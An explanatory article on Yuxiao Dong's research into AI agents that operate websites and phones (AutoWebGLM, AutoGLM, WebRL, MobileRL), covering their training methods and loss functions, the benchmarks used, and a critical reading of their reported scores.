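# Yuxiao Dong's work on web and phone agents: AutoWebGLM and AutoGLM

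## Yuxiao Dong's role and how screen-operating agents work

Yuxiao Dong is an associate professor of computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Since 2024 he has been a senior author on a series of papers about language models that operate websites and phones on a user's behalf. A user types a request, such as one for a table for three on Friday evening, and the model clicks, types and scrolls through the same pages a person would. The two main systems in the series are AutoWebGLM (April 2024), which browses the web, and AutoGLM (October 2024), which operates both a browser and Android phones. Tsinghua researchers built them with Zhipu, a Chinese AI company now known as Z.ai, and both systems are named after Zhipu's GLM language models.

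In this literature, an agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing one action at a time and seeing the result of each. The agents here work through the graphical user interface (GUI), the screen of buttons, menus and text boxes that people use to operate a device. Programs normally communicate through commands written for software, and a GUI is an awkward substitute, but it is the only interface that nearly every website and app offers.

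### Dong, Tsinghua and Zhipu

Before Dong turned to agents, much of his research concerned graphs, meaning networks of linked items such as friends on a social network. He worked at Microsoft Research and Meta AI before joining Tsinghua University. His Tsinghua staff page, *Yuxiao DONG*, lists him in the Knowledge Engineering Group and gives a 2017 doctorate from the University of Notre Dame. On his personal page, *Yuxiao Dong*, he writes that his recent work with collaborators on language models and reinforcement learning "has been transferred into several open-sourced LLMs and products". He does not name the products, but *ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on desktop agents that Dong co-wrote, reports that AutoGLM's builders adopted its training method.

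His formal tie to the company is less clear. The agent papers list Tsinghua as his only affiliation. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, lists him as a member of the Z.ai organization on his account page, *Yuxiao Dong*. Tech Buzz China's *DONG Yuxiao (董昱潇)* (2026) lists him under both Tsinghua and Zhipu, as a "senior collaborator on GLM models". Neither listing is evidence that the company employs him.

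Dong is second to last of eleven authors on the AutoWebGLM paper, by Lai, Liu and colleagues (2024). He and Jie Tang, also of Tsinghua, are its corresponding authors, the contacts for questions about the work. On the AutoGLM paper, by Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), he is 29th of 30, just before Tang. He is last on *WebRL*, by Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), which describes the training method behind AutoGLM's web skills, and on the phone-agent paper *MobileRL*, by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025). On *ComputerRL* he is second to last, again just before Tang.

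Computer science papers customarily list the people who did most of the building and writing first and those who supervised the work last. Dong's positions therefore suggest that he directed or advised these projects. His own page offers some support for this, since it names Yifan Xu, the first author of *MobileRL*, as his doctoral student. Dong's positions do not show that he devised a particular algorithm, wrote code or chose an experiment. The order of the AutoGLM list is even less informative because 27 of its 30 names run alphabetically by first name.

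Students did much of the hands-on work, often as interns at Zhipu. Seven of the eleven AutoWebGLM authors were interns there when they did their work, as were the first authors on *WebRL*, *MobileRL* and *ComputerRL* for at least part of the time. Xiao Liu, who is affiliated with both Tsinghua and Zhipu, is first author on AutoGLM and an equal lead contributor on the other four papers, so Liu is a better starting point than Dong for technical details across the series. The mixed author lists also mean that people working for Zhipu measured the performance of its own systems.

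### The loop

In a demonstration by Liu and colleagues, a user asks AutoGLM to book a table for three at Megan's Kitchen for 7:30 p.m. on October 23, 2024, through the reservation site OpenTable.

In outline, such a task begins when the agent receives the restaurant's page and picks one action, perhaps choosing "3" from the party-size menu. Software attached to the browser carries out the action, and the agent receives the changed page. It sets the date next, then the time. If 7:30 is full and the page offers 7:00 and 8:15 instead, a fixed script would break, but the agent can choose again from whatever is now on the screen. The cycle repeats until the agent issues a special action called "finish" or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

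Lai and colleagues write the AutoWebGLM version of this as a pair of equations:

Aₜ = π(Sₜ | Hₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = T(Sₜ, Aₜ)

Sₜ, the state at step t, consists of the page's HTML (the code that describes a webpage as a tree of nested elements), its address and the scroll position. Hₜ is the history of what has happened so far. The policy π, here the trained model, picks the action Aₜ based on Sₜ and Hₜ. T is the website's response, which produces the next state. Without the history, an agent whose click had no effect would see an identical page and could well keep clicking the same button.

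Phone agents work the same way, except that their inputs and actions differ. Xu and colleagues' agents receive a screenshot and a structured list of what is on the screen, and their actions include tap, swipe, type, "back" and "home".

To pick an action, an agent needs two abilities that later papers in the series treat separately. Planning is deciding what to do next, such as setting the party size, and grounding is finding where on the screen to do it, such as the small menu to the left of the date. An agent can be good at one and poor at the other.

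Step limits vary from test to test. *WebRL* puts the ideal solution to a task in WebArena, a set of practice websites, at about 10 steps on average. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026), a paper on web agents, allows 25 steps there, which leaves room for a fair number of wrong turns. "Finish" is only the agent's signal that it is done. An agent can finish without having booked a table, so someone or something else has to check the result.

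### How a model learns to do this

A general-purpose language model can run the loop without special training, but in 2023 it did so badly. In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that their best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, completed 14.41% of tasks, compared with 78.24% for people. Those figures are now out of date, but they explain why groups such as Dong's set out to train models specifically for the job.

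Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model further to reproduce example answers or actions. For an agent, the examples come from trajectories, the full sequences of screens and actions from individual attempts at a task. Given a recording of a person booking a table, training can raise the probability that the model gives to that person's action at each screen. When the examples are an expert's actions, researchers also call this behavior cloning. An expert who never opens the wrong restaurant's page leaves no example of how to get back from it, and Liu and colleagues report that agents trained on flawless demonstrations recover poorly from mistakes. Curriculum learning starts with easy tasks, such as a single click, and moves on to whole bookings.

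Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. For the same OpenTable page, the better answer might be a click on 7:30 and the worse one a click on 7:00. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, without a separate model to score answers.

In rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT), the model tries a task many times, and the researchers fine-tune it on only its successful attempts.

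Reinforcement learning (RL) also uses the model's own attempts. It makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and most versions also learn from failures by making the actions behind them less likely. The reward carries little information, however. Qi and colleagues give 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else, so an attempt with nine correct clicks and a wrong tenth gets the same reward as one with ten wrong clicks. A program can check whether a task was completed if a simple rule is enough. Otherwise, researchers train a reward model to judge this. The one in *WebRL* is a language model that takes in the instruction, the list of actions and the final page, then outputs yes or no, and a mistaken yes rewards the agent for a failed attempt.

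### Two ways of keeping score

A recorded dataset tests whether an agent chooses the same action a person took. The standard example for the web is Mind2Web, for which Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) collected 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, averaging 7.3 actions per task. At each step, the model gets a saved page rather than a live website, along with the correct list of earlier actions, and must name the right element and operation. The step success rate is the share of steps where it gets both right, and the task success rate is the share of tasks where it gets every step right.

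A live environment lets the agent act and then checks the outcome. Five of them recur in this line of work:

- MiniWoB++ consists of small, simplified webpages, each with a short exercise; Deng and colleagues put the average at 3.6 actions.
- WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service, and its checks look for the result, for instance whether an order now exists.
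- WebArena-Lite is a set of 165 WebArena tasks that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *VisualAgentBench*, selected and cleaned up, dropping those that span several websites.
- AndroidLab has 138 tasks in nine phone apps, and *AndroidLab* (2024) uses information on the phone's screen to tell whether each is complete.
- AndroidWorld, by Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024) at Google, has 116 tasks in 20 apps, with names, dates and other details that change from run to run.

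The "live" websites are copies that Zhou and colleagues host themselves to avoid changing content and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out. This makes results repeatable, but it also removes some of what a booking agent would run into on the open internet. Of the two Android tests, AndroidLab starts every task from the same fixed state, as *Android Coach* (2026) points out. Two agents therefore face identical conditions, but an agent could also do well by learning those particular conditions. AndroidWorld's changing details make that harder.

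Dong co-authored *VisualAgentBench* and lists AndroidLab among his works, so his group has scored its agents partly on tests it made itself. Automatic checks leave little room for generous marking, but the group still chose the tasks. Results on WebArena and AndroidWorld are somewhat more persuasive because other groups made those tests.

Step scores and task scores can look alike, since both are percentages labelled "success rate". Suppose an agent gets each step right 60% of the time, independently of the others. It would then get every step of a five-step task right about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). At Mind2Web's average length of 7.3 steps, that falls to between 2% and 3%. To get nine in ten five-step tasks fully right, the agent would need to get about 98% of steps right.

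Real results show a similar gap between step and task scores. The model with the highest step score in the original Mind2Web experiments got 52.0% of steps right on familiar websites but completed only 5.2% of tasks. If each step succeeded independently, the model would have less than a 1% chance of completing a task of average length. The actual task score is higher because tasks vary in length and difficulty, and the short, easy ones raise the total. A smaller version of the same model got fewer steps right (50.3%) but completed more tasks (7.1%). The difference is about five tasks out of 252 and may be chance, but it does mean that step scores can't reliably rank two agents.

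No formula converts a recorded-test score into a live one, because recorded tests can either understate or overstate an agent's ability. They understate it when a task has several valid routes. An agent that picks the date before the party size has done nothing wrong, but it fails to match the recording. *ScribeAgent* (2024), which describes another web agent, found that similar flaws in Mind2Web's evaluation understated its results, and that accounting for them raised task success and element accuracy by 8% on average. Recorded tests also give no credit for recovering from a wrong click, which a live agent can do by going back and trying again. They overstate ability because every step begins from a correct history, so the agent never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. Some versions make the task easier still. In its Mind2Web tests, *Why Generate a Click?* crops each page so that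 the correct element is always visible, while a live agent may have to scroll to find it.

The two scores can move in opposite directions. When Xu and colleagues added reinforcement learning to their larger phone agent, its task success on AndroidWorld rose from 66.2% to 80.2%, but its step success on the harder version of AndroidControl, a recorded dataset, fell from 77.5% to 73.9%. Anyone judging by step success alone would have concluded that the training had made the agent worse. The agent may have found its own ways to complete tasks, which no longer matched the recordings. It may also have forgotten some of what it had learned from AndroidControl, which was used in the earlier training but not in the reinforcement learning.

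Reporting step scores was reasonable in 2023. *AgentBench* (2023), another test suite on Dong's list of works, made step success its main measure for web browsing because even the best models completed only single-digit percentages of whole tasks, too few to tell them apart. Recorded tests also take few resources to run, and *Why Generate a Click?*, from October 2026, still uses Mind2Web alongside MiniWoB++ and WebArena. AutoWebGLM's results include both kinds of score, with 59.5% of steps correct on Mind2Web and 18.2% of tasks completed on WebArena.

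## AutoWebGLM: a small model trained to browse the web

AutoWebGLM consists of an open language model, ChatGLM3-6B, and the software that connects it to a browser. ChatGLM3-6B has about six billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), which made it small even in April 2024. Lai and colleagues nevertheless described the trained system as outperforming GPT-4 at web navigation. In their view, earlier agents lacked a set of actions that would work on any website, and there were few good recordings of people completing web tasks to train on. Pages were also too long, as one with a lot of content could run to 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) or more.

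### What the model receives and what it can do

At each step, the model receives the user's task, a simplified version of the page's HTML, the scroll position, the page's total height, and the commands it has already issued. It does not receive a picture of the page, but a text-recognition program reads any words inside images and passes them on as text.

The model answers with one of ten commands and a short comment explaining it. Four commands operate an element on the page: click, hover, select from a menu, and type. Four are for moving around: scroll, go back or forward, jump to an address, and switch tabs. "Finish" ends the task with an answer, and "user_input" asks the user to step in. *OpenWebAgent* (Iong, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a browser toolkit from the same group, shows AutoWebGLM reserving a dinner for four at a Chinese restaurant. It sets the number of diners, picks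 a restaurant and a time, and asks the user for a verification code.

### Pruning the page

The HTML pruner starts from the elements that a user can operate. Iong and colleagues' toolkit selects an element if it is on the screen, nothing covers it, and it shows some sign of being clickable, such as a link or button tag, an attached script, or a cursor that turns into a pointer.

The rest of the procedure, as Lai and colleagues give it, runs like this:

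1. For each operable element, collect its ancestors (the elements that enclose it), its descendants (the elements inside it) and its siblings (the elements that share its parent). Limits cap how many levels, children and siblings to take.
2. Repeat for a set number of rounds, with smaller limits each time.
3. Go through the page from the innermost elements outward and delete everything that the earlier steps did not collect. Also delete empty wrappers, meaning elements with no text, no attributes and at most one child. The outermost element always stays.

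Here is an invented restaurant page:

```
page
  div A
    div B
      heading "Dinner, Friday"
      menu "Party size" (options 2, 3, 4)
      button "7:30 pm"
  div C
    paragraph "Our chef trained in Lyon..."
    paragraph "We opened in 1998..."
```

Suppose the limits are three levels, three children and two siblings, with a single round. The operable elements are the menu and the button. Starting from the menu, the pruner collects B, A and the page above it, the three options inside it, and the heading and button beside it. Starting from the button adds no new elements. The pruner removes div C and its two paragraphs because they weren't collected. It also removes div A, which was collected but is an empty wrapper, and moves B up into its place. This reduces the twelve elements to eight and keeps everything needed to book the table.

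Real pages shrink far more. Iong and colleagues ran their version on dozens of pages from each of 16 popular websites. On average, it took about six milliseconds to reduce a page from 2,670 elements to 52 and shorten its HTML by 99%.

Those figures measure only compression, so a pruner could score just as well after deleting a button the agent needs. The rules also don't depend on the task. If a user asks when the invented restaurant opened, the agent never receives the answer, because the sentence about 1998 isn't close enough to a control. *Prune4Web* (2025) addresses this by having a language model write a short program for each task that scores and ranks every element on the full page. The published ablation of AutoWebGLM (a comparison of versions with parts left out) varies only the training, so it is unknown how much the pruner contributed to the results.

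### The training data

Lai and colleagues assembled about 10,000 trajectories, using a mixture of people, rules and OpenAI's models.

The easiest training data teaches the model to read a page. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-Turbo simplified HTML and had it write questions and answers about what the site or a particular button was for. The next set of data covers single-step tasks. The researchers first had GPT-3.5-Turbo invent both the task and the action, but too many of the actions were wrong, and the errors were hard to spot. They then used a rule to pick a real button, link or text box, and had GPT-3.5-Turbo write a task that operating it would complete. This guarantees that the browser can carry out the action, but the task may not be one that anyone would ask for.

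Longer tasks required human annotators. For each website, the team drafted 50 tasks with the help of a prompting technique and kept about 20 that looked feasible. Twenty annotators then spent a month carrying out tasks in Chrome while a plugin recorded their actions, including logins and CAPTCHAs. If a task turned out to be impossible, the annotator could reword or abandon it.

The team wanted the model to learn some reasoning along with the actions, but recorded clicks don't include the reasons for them. Asking annotators to write down their thoughts at every step would have been slow, so GPT-4 supplied the reasons, using the task, the full list of actions and the important parts of each page. An earlier attempt to do this one step at a time had cost more and produced inconsistent explanations. AutoWebGLM therefore learned human actions paired with GPT-4's guesses about why people took them,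 which matters for the later comparison between the two models.

Finally, the team added the training sets of Mind2Web and MiniWoB++.

### Three stages of training

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning with curriculum learning. The model trains first on reading pages and taking single actions, then on the long recorded tasks.

A model trained only to imitate can produce a plausible action that ignores the current page. The second stage uses DPO to reduce this. The model attempted each long-task example from the training set 20 times, and the researchers kept the examples it got right between 1 and 19 times. They excluded those it always got right because there were no mistakes to learn from, and those it always got wrong because that suggested a fault in the data. They then paired the right answer with each of the model's distinct mistakes, which gave about 13,000 pairs. Lai and colleagues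 call this stage reinforcement learning, but the model answers questions about recorded tasks rather than acting on a live website.

For one pair, the DPO loss is:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here x is the model's input, y_w is the right output, and y_l is the wrong one. π is the model being trained, π_ref is a frozen copy of it from the end of the first stage, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which the team set to 0.15, controls how quickly the loss levels off as the model moves away from the frozen copy.

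Suppose the frozen copy gives the right and the wrong click a probability of 0.4 each. At first both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Training then raises the right click to 0.6 and lowers the wrong one to 0.2. The ratios become 1.5 and 0.5, the difference between their logarithms is 1.099, and multiplying by 0.15 gives 0.165. Since σ(0.165) is about 0.541, the loss is now 0.614. The right click is now three times as likely as the wrong one, but the loss has fallen only slightly, so training on this pair keeps pushing the model in the same direction.

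The DPO loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other, so it can be just as low when the model becomes less likely to choose the right click. If the right click had instead fallen to 0.3 and the wrong one to 0.1, the loss would also be 0.614. Lai and colleagues found that DPO alone made training unstable, and they added the ordinary fine-tuning loss, −log π(y_w | x). This loss is higher when the right click is less likely. It is 0.51 in the original example and 1.20 in this one.

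It is unclear how AutoWebGLM weights its two losses. The paper's equation multiplies the DPO loss by a factor λ and leaves the fine-tuning loss unweighted, but its appendix applies a factor of 0.8 to the fine-tuning loss. The DPO loss has 1.25 times the weight of the fine-tuning loss if the appendix is right, or 0.8 times if 0.8 is meant to be the value of λ. Anyone reproducing the work would have to try both.

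The third stage, rejection sampling fine-tuning, took place on practice websites because network restrictions ruled out real ones. In MiniWoB++, the model attempted newly generated exercises and the environment checked the outcomes, yielding about 15,000 successful trajectories. For WebArena, the researchers wrote new requests based on the benchmark's templates, had the model try each one 64 times and checked the results with handwritten rules, yielding 240 successful trajectories. They fine-tuned separately on the two collections, so the results use the name AutoWebGLM for three models: a WebArena specialist, a MiniWoB++ specialist and the general version from the second stage.

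### Results

The table shows the model's scores, in percentages, as training progressed. AutoWebBench is the group's own test, taken from the long recorded tasks, and its scores are averages of four parts.

| Test | Measure | GPT-4 | After SFT | After DPO | After RFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoWebBench | steps | 37.8 | 61.8 | 62.7 | n/a |
| Mind2Web | steps | 30.9 | 56.7 | 59.5 | n/a |
| MiniWoB++ | tasks | 32.1 | 81.7 | 80.8 | 89.3 |
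| WebArena | tasks | 14.4 | 8.3 | 8.5 | 18.2 |

DPO slightly improved results on the two recorded tests and slightly lowered them on MiniWoB++. On WebArena, it raised the score by 0.2 points, or about two of the 812 tasks. Practice on the WebArena sites raised it by nearly 80 tasks, using only 240 examples.

In the first stage, most of the improvement came from the human recordings of long tasks. A model trained only on page reading and single actions got 23.5% of steps right on AutoWebBench. A model trained only on the long tasks got 60.2%, and one trained on both got 61.8%. Lai and colleagues call the benefit of combining them significant, but it was 0.7 to 2.8 points across the four tests. They also report that the model trained without page reading and single actions made basic operating errors.

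### Does it outperform GPT-4?

On all four tests AutoWebGLM has the higher score. What that means depends on how each side prepared.

AutoWebBench has English and Chinese tasks, each divided into websites that appear in the training data and websites that do not. AutoWebGLM gets between 58.6% and 65.4% of steps right on the four parts, compared with 36.3% to 39.7% for GPT-4. Its score is about six points lower on unfamiliar sites in English and four points lower in Chinese, so a good deal of what it learned carries over to new sites. But the test comes from the same annotation project as the training data, and it counts a step as right when it matches the recorded one. AutoWebGLM has also picked up the annotators' habits from thousands of these recordings, which raises its score.

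AutoWebGLM does less well on Mind2Web, scoring 59.5% against 66.9% for Html-T5-XL, a web agent that Lai and colleagues list at 543 billion parameters. Their table marks several competitors as fine-tuned on Mind2Web's training set but does not mark AutoWebGLM, although its training data included that set. GPT-4 was also tested differently, choosing among 10 candidate elements at each step while most of the others had 50.

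For MiniWoB++, the third stage used the same exercise generators as the test. Lai and colleagues ran 100 attempts at each of 56 exercises. GPT-4's scores on single exercises are nearly all 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, which suggests three attempts at each. So few attempts would make its average imprecise, but they couldn't explain the 57-point gap between GPT-4 and AutoWebGLM. Html-T5-XL, also fine-tuned for these exercises, is a closer match at 85.6%. AutoWebGLM beats it overall but completes only half of the flight bookings, compared with 99% for Html-T5-XL.

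The claim is weakest on WebArena. Before practising on the test's own sites, AutoWebGLM scored 8.5%, well behind GPT-4's 14.4%. Lai and colleagues wrote new practice requests to avoid overlap with the test, but WebArena's 812 tasks come from just 241 templates, such as "fork" followed by the name of a code project, and the practice requests came from templates too. Such practice teaches a model which kinds of request to expect and where to go on these particular sites, and GPT-4 had none. Knowing a template doesn't guarantee success, though. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 often solved one version of a task and failed another, since forking one project is much easier than forking all of a company's projects. Lai and colleagues say openly that this stage was meant to produce a specialist, and it did.

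GPT-4's 14.4% was also a weak baseline. It matches the score Zhou and colleagues had published the year before for GPT-4 prompted with instructions and two worked examples. In their experiments, GPT-4 scored 11.7% when the prompt told it to stop if a task seemed impossible, because it gave up on more than half of the feasible tasks. Removing that instruction raised the score to 14.4%, a gain of 2.7 points, compared with AutoWebGLM's 3.8-point lead over GPT-4.

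Six months later, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *AgentOccam* how much GPT-4's results could improve without training. They used GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of the model, and changed only the input it received and the commands it could use. They removed little-used actions such as hovering, replaced scrolling with the full page, cut repeated text and kept only the relevant parts of earlier pages. They also added two commands for making and dropping plans. Success on WebArena rose from 16.5% to 43.1%. AutoWebGLM had page-handling software designed around it, so the AutoWebGLM paper's comparison with GPT-4 was partly a comparison of software.

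It is fair to claim only that in April 2024 a six-billion-parameter model, after practice on the websites in question, beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt. That was still useful to know, because Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and no such training, completed 0.6% of WebArena tasks, so size alone was clearly not enough. AutoWebGLM was also reasonably quick, taking about five seconds per step, roughly half of it spent waiting for the model.

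The scores are now far out of date. In *WebChallenger*, Hwang, Zhang and Padwal (2026) list AutoWebGLM at 18.2% and the best fine-tuned open model in their comparison at 48.4%. Their own agent explores each website in advance and reads pages section by section. It scores 56.3% without fine-tuning, using GLM-4-32B, a later and larger model from Zhipu. On WebArena-Lite, the same model completed 19.4% of tasks in a basic setup and 58.8% with their software. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 67.3% on WebArena-Verified, a revised version of WebArena.

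Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebArena-Pro* that WebArena carries changes over from one task to the next, so an agent's mistake can spoil a later test. Their replacement resets the sites each time and gives each of its 300 tasks a separate template. The best agents in November 2026, running on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, completed 62.3% of the tasks.

### Where it went wrong

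Lai and colleagues sorted AutoWebGLM's errors into four groups: hallucinations (44%), poor recognition of graphics (28%), misreading of the task (20%) and pop-ups (8%). All four percentages are multiples of four, so the sample could have been as small as 25 errors, and the exact shares may not be reliable.

The paper's examples show how the agent fails. Asked for basic facts about natural language processing, it answered without opening a page. Asked to summarise a recent breakthrough in renewable energy, it summarised a general overview instead. When a newsletter pop-up appeared while it was choosing a toaster, it tried to scroll, couldn't, and ended the task. Asked where Beijing lies relative to Shanghai on a map, it searched for "Beijing" and replied "Northside". The answer is roughly right, but the paper counts the case as a failure to use the map.

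Lai and colleagues also judge several of the agent's successes generously. When asked for a child's Christmas gift, the agent opened the first product on a results page, a camera, and recommended it. They say the system reached "a practically usable level for real-world web tasks", but for real websites they offer demonstrations like these and no task completion rate. On WebArena, even the specialist model failed more than four in five tasks.

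Dong and his co-authors acknowledged that working from HTML has limits. AutoWebGLM struggles with maps, animations and video, and it may do worse on unfamiliar sites or those with unusual logic. They proposed adding screenshots to the HTML and having the agent check whether each action had worked. They also suggested moving to phones, where the small screen holds fewer elements, although gestures and tighter security create other difficulties.

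## AutoGLM: planning, clicking and learning by trial and error

Liu and colleagues built AutoGLM around two ideas. They used separate models for planning and clicking, and they trained the planner by reinforcement learning on practice tasks that changed as it improved.

### Separating the plan from the click

An agent that works from screenshots usually has to output the exact position of each click. In the paper's example, a single model has to decide to press a "Submit" button and also produce the coordinates [823, 684]. Liu and colleagues found that existing models were better at choosing a sensible step than at locating the right element on the screen, and they trace most errors in tests of such agents to selecting the wrong element.

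AutoGLM's planner describes the element to click, such as "the 'Submit' button on the bottom right". A second model, the grounder, finds that button on the screen and returns its coordinates, [823, 684]. This split lets each model train on its own kind of data. Software can generate grounding examples in bulk from ordinary screens, whereas planning examples require whole attempts at tasks.

To test the split, the team kept OpenAI's models as planners and attached its own grounder. On the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, GPT-4o's success rate with screenshots rose from 18.2% to 27.3%, and that of GPT-4 Vision, an older model, rose from 18.8% to 36.4%. GPT-4o gained only 3.8 points when it worked from text, probably because an agent reading HTML can find an element more easily by using its label.

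This is good evidence that grounding was limiting the planners' performance. It is less clear how well the result would hold on other sites, because the paper gives no details of the grounder's training data, which may have included these sites. The paper also doesn't explain why GPT-4 Vision gained about twice as much as its successor. Separating planning from grounding also creates a new way to fail, because the planner's description has to identify a single element. On a page with six "Add to cart" buttons, the description must also specify the product.

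### WebRL: practice that adjusts to the model

If the planner picks the wrong step, the grounder can't correct it. The team couldn't retrain OpenAI's models, so it trained its own planners with WebRL, a method Qi and colleagues describe in detail. The team started with GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters that completed 6.1% of WebArena-Lite tasks. Supervised fine-tuning on about 1,000 human demonstrations raised this to 22.4%, but then the team had no more demonstrations or tasks to train on.

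WebRL continues from there in phases, each of which starts by rewriting instructions that the model failed, making some easier and some harder. A critic, which is a copy of the model trained to estimate the chance of success, scores the new instructions, and WebRL keeps those scored between 0.05 and 0.75. This excludes tasks so hard that the model would almost never earn a reward and tasks so easy that it has little left to learn from them. One failed task was to find order quantities in a report on best-selling products. The model could complete a rewritten version that specified a yearly interval for the report. According to Qi and colleagues, succeeding at the clearer version also helped with the original.

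The model then attempts the tasks, and the reward model judges each attempt. Its judgments matched the benchmark's checks 80.8% of the time and human labels on 100 attempts 79.4% of the time. GPT-4, given the same information, matched them 71% to 72% of the time. The reward model's errors, about one judgment in five, make the training noisier but don't inflate the final scores, which come from the benchmark's checks.

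WebRL uses the verdicts to update the model with this loss:

L(π) = E[ ( β log [π(a | s, I) / π_ref(a | s, I)] − A(s, a, I) )² ]

I is the user's instruction, s is the current page plus the earlier actions, and a is an action from the training data. π is the model being trained, and π_ref is a frozen copy from the end of the previous phase. A, the advantage, measures how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted. β controls how close π stays to π_ref, and E is an average over the training data.

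The loss for an action is zero when the logarithm of the ratio equals A/β. If the previous model gave a click a probability of 0.5, and the click has an advantage of 0.3, then with β at 1 the loss is zero at a probability of 0.5 × e^0.3, or about 0.67. With β at 3, it is zero at about 0.55. The update gets smaller as the probability nears this target and reverses if it overshoots, whereas a simpler reinforcement learning update would keep making the click more likely for as long as its advantage stayed positive. With an advantage of −0.3 and β at 1, the target falls to about 0.37, so the model learns from bad actions as well as good ones.

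Limiting drift doesn't entirely stop the model from forgetting earlier tasks, so WebRL also replays successful actions from earlier phases. It uses only those to which the current model gives a probability between 0.5 and 0.95. In a one-phase trial, this range led to a score of 31.5%, compared with 29.1% for replaying everything. The difference is four tasks, which is weak evidence for those exact limits. Replaying only actions below 0.5 led to a clearly lower score of 23.0%.

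After training with WebRL, GLM-4-9B completed 43.0% of WebArena-Lite tasks, compared with 31.5% after training with DigiRL, an earlier reinforcement learning method that uses a fixed set of tasks. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 42.4% with WebRL in its 8-billion-parameter version and 49.1% in its 70-billion-parameter version. When Qi and colleagues removed parts of the method from the smaller Llama model's training, its final score fell to between 20.0% and 34.5%. The model scored slightly lower than it had before reinforcement learning when they removed both replay and the limit on drift.

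The trained agents were also better at recovering from failed steps. Models that had only imitated demonstrations often repeated an action that wasn't working, such as scrolling down. When a search for "Pharmacy near CMU within a 20-minute walking distance" found nothing useful, the WebRL agent shortened it to "Pharmacy near CMU" and tried again.

### AutoGLM's results in 2024

Liu and colleagues ran the full system on two web tests and two phone tests. For OpenTable, they compared its results with the scores that Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024) reported in *Agent Q* for GPT-4o and for their own booking agent, also called Agent Q.

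| Test | AutoGLM | Comparison | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Lite | 55.2% | GPT-4o 18.2% | automatic checks |
| OpenTable | 96.2% | GPT-4o 62.6%, Agent Q 81.7% | people for AutoGLM, GPT-4 Vision for the others |
| AndroidLab | 36.2% | GPT-4o 31.2%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29.0% | automatic checks |
| Seven Chinese phone apps | 89.7% | none | people |

A second attempt raised AutoGLM's WebArena-Lite score to 59.1%. A retry would help with looking something up, but less with shopping, where a failed first attempt may already have placed the wrong order.

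Liu and colleagues report that AutoGLM trained in the web test environments. GPT-4o did not, which partly explains why it scored 37 points lower on WebArena-Lite. AutoGLM also scored 12 points higher than the WebRL paper's GLM-4-9B model, which reads HTML. Those extra points could come from a larger model, the grounder or more training. Liu and colleagues don't report AutoGLM's size or its score without the grounder, and the published tests of the grounder used OpenAI's planners.

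The OpenTable comparison is even less exact. Putta and colleagues did not release their test set, so the AutoGLM team wrote 200 new requests based on the one example in the *Agent Q* paper, a table for four at Cecconi's. GPT-4o and Agent Q had been tested earlier on different requests, when different tables were free. People judged AutoGLM's bookings on the live site, while GPT-4 Vision had judged the earlier attempts by checking the date and time, party size, contact details and final click. AutoGLM's score of 96.2% would also mean 192.4 successful bookings out of 200. It may be an average over several runs or judges, but the team doesn't explain it.

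Putta and colleagues also report a higher score for Agent Q, 95.4%, when it could search, meaning that it explored where several possible actions led before choosing one. There are good reasons to leave this score out of the comparison, because searching requires undoing actions, and they warn that live websites don't always allow this. Still, AutoGLM's lead over this version of Agent Q was less than one percentage point, and the two were tested on different sets of requests.

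On AndroidLab, AutoGLM completed seven more of the 138 tasks than GPT-4o did. It was the best of the agents tested in 2024, but it failed nearly two thirds of the tasks.

The Chinese app test came closest to everyday use. It ran on physical phones, in WeChat, Meituan (delivery), Taobao (shopping), Dianping (restaurant guide), Amap (maps), Xiaohongshu (social media) and 12306 (rail booking). Requests included ordering a coconut latte with half sugar and checking when a shirt would arrive. Judges rated each attempt a success, partial success or failure, and the 89.7% includes only full successes.

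The paper does not give the number of requests. If there were 29, then 26 successes would give 89.7%, and the agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 96%. With several hundred requests, the range would shrink to a few points either way. The developers also chose the requests themselves, from tasks they considered frequent. The result is reasonable evidence that AutoGLM could handle common errands in apps its developers had prepared for, but it is little evidence of how well it would handle unusual requests.

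### MobileRL and ComputerRL

The group's next phone agent scored much higher on the standard tests. In *MobileRL* (2025), Xu and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model that scored 53.6% on AndroidLab and 80.2% on AndroidWorld. Its AndroidWorld score started at 7.7%, rose to 48.1% after training on demonstrated actions, and reached 66.2% after training on demonstrations with written reasoning. Reinforcement learning added the last 14 points.

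MobileRL does without WebRL's critic. The model attempts each task 16 times, and training makes its actions more likely in attempts that earned more than the group's average reward and less likely in those that earned less. If every success earned the same reward, long attempts would have more influence on the model simply because they contain more steps. Xu and colleagues therefore reduce the reward for detours:

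R = r × (1 − α × (T − T_min) / T)

Here r is 1 for success and 0 for failure, T is the number of steps in the attempt, and T_min is the number in the shortest successful attempt at the same task. The team set α, which scales the penalty, to 1.0. If the shortest success takes 6 steps, a 10-step success gets a reward of 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. A failed attempt gets 0 regardless of length.

The effect of a 0.6 score depends on the other attempts. In an invented group of three, if one of the other attempts succeeded in six steps and the other failed, the average is 0.53 and training makes the 10-step route slightly more likely. If both of the others succeeded in six steps, the average is 0.87 and training makes the 10-step route less likely, even though it worked. The formula penalises all extra steps equally, including a step spent checking an order before placing it.

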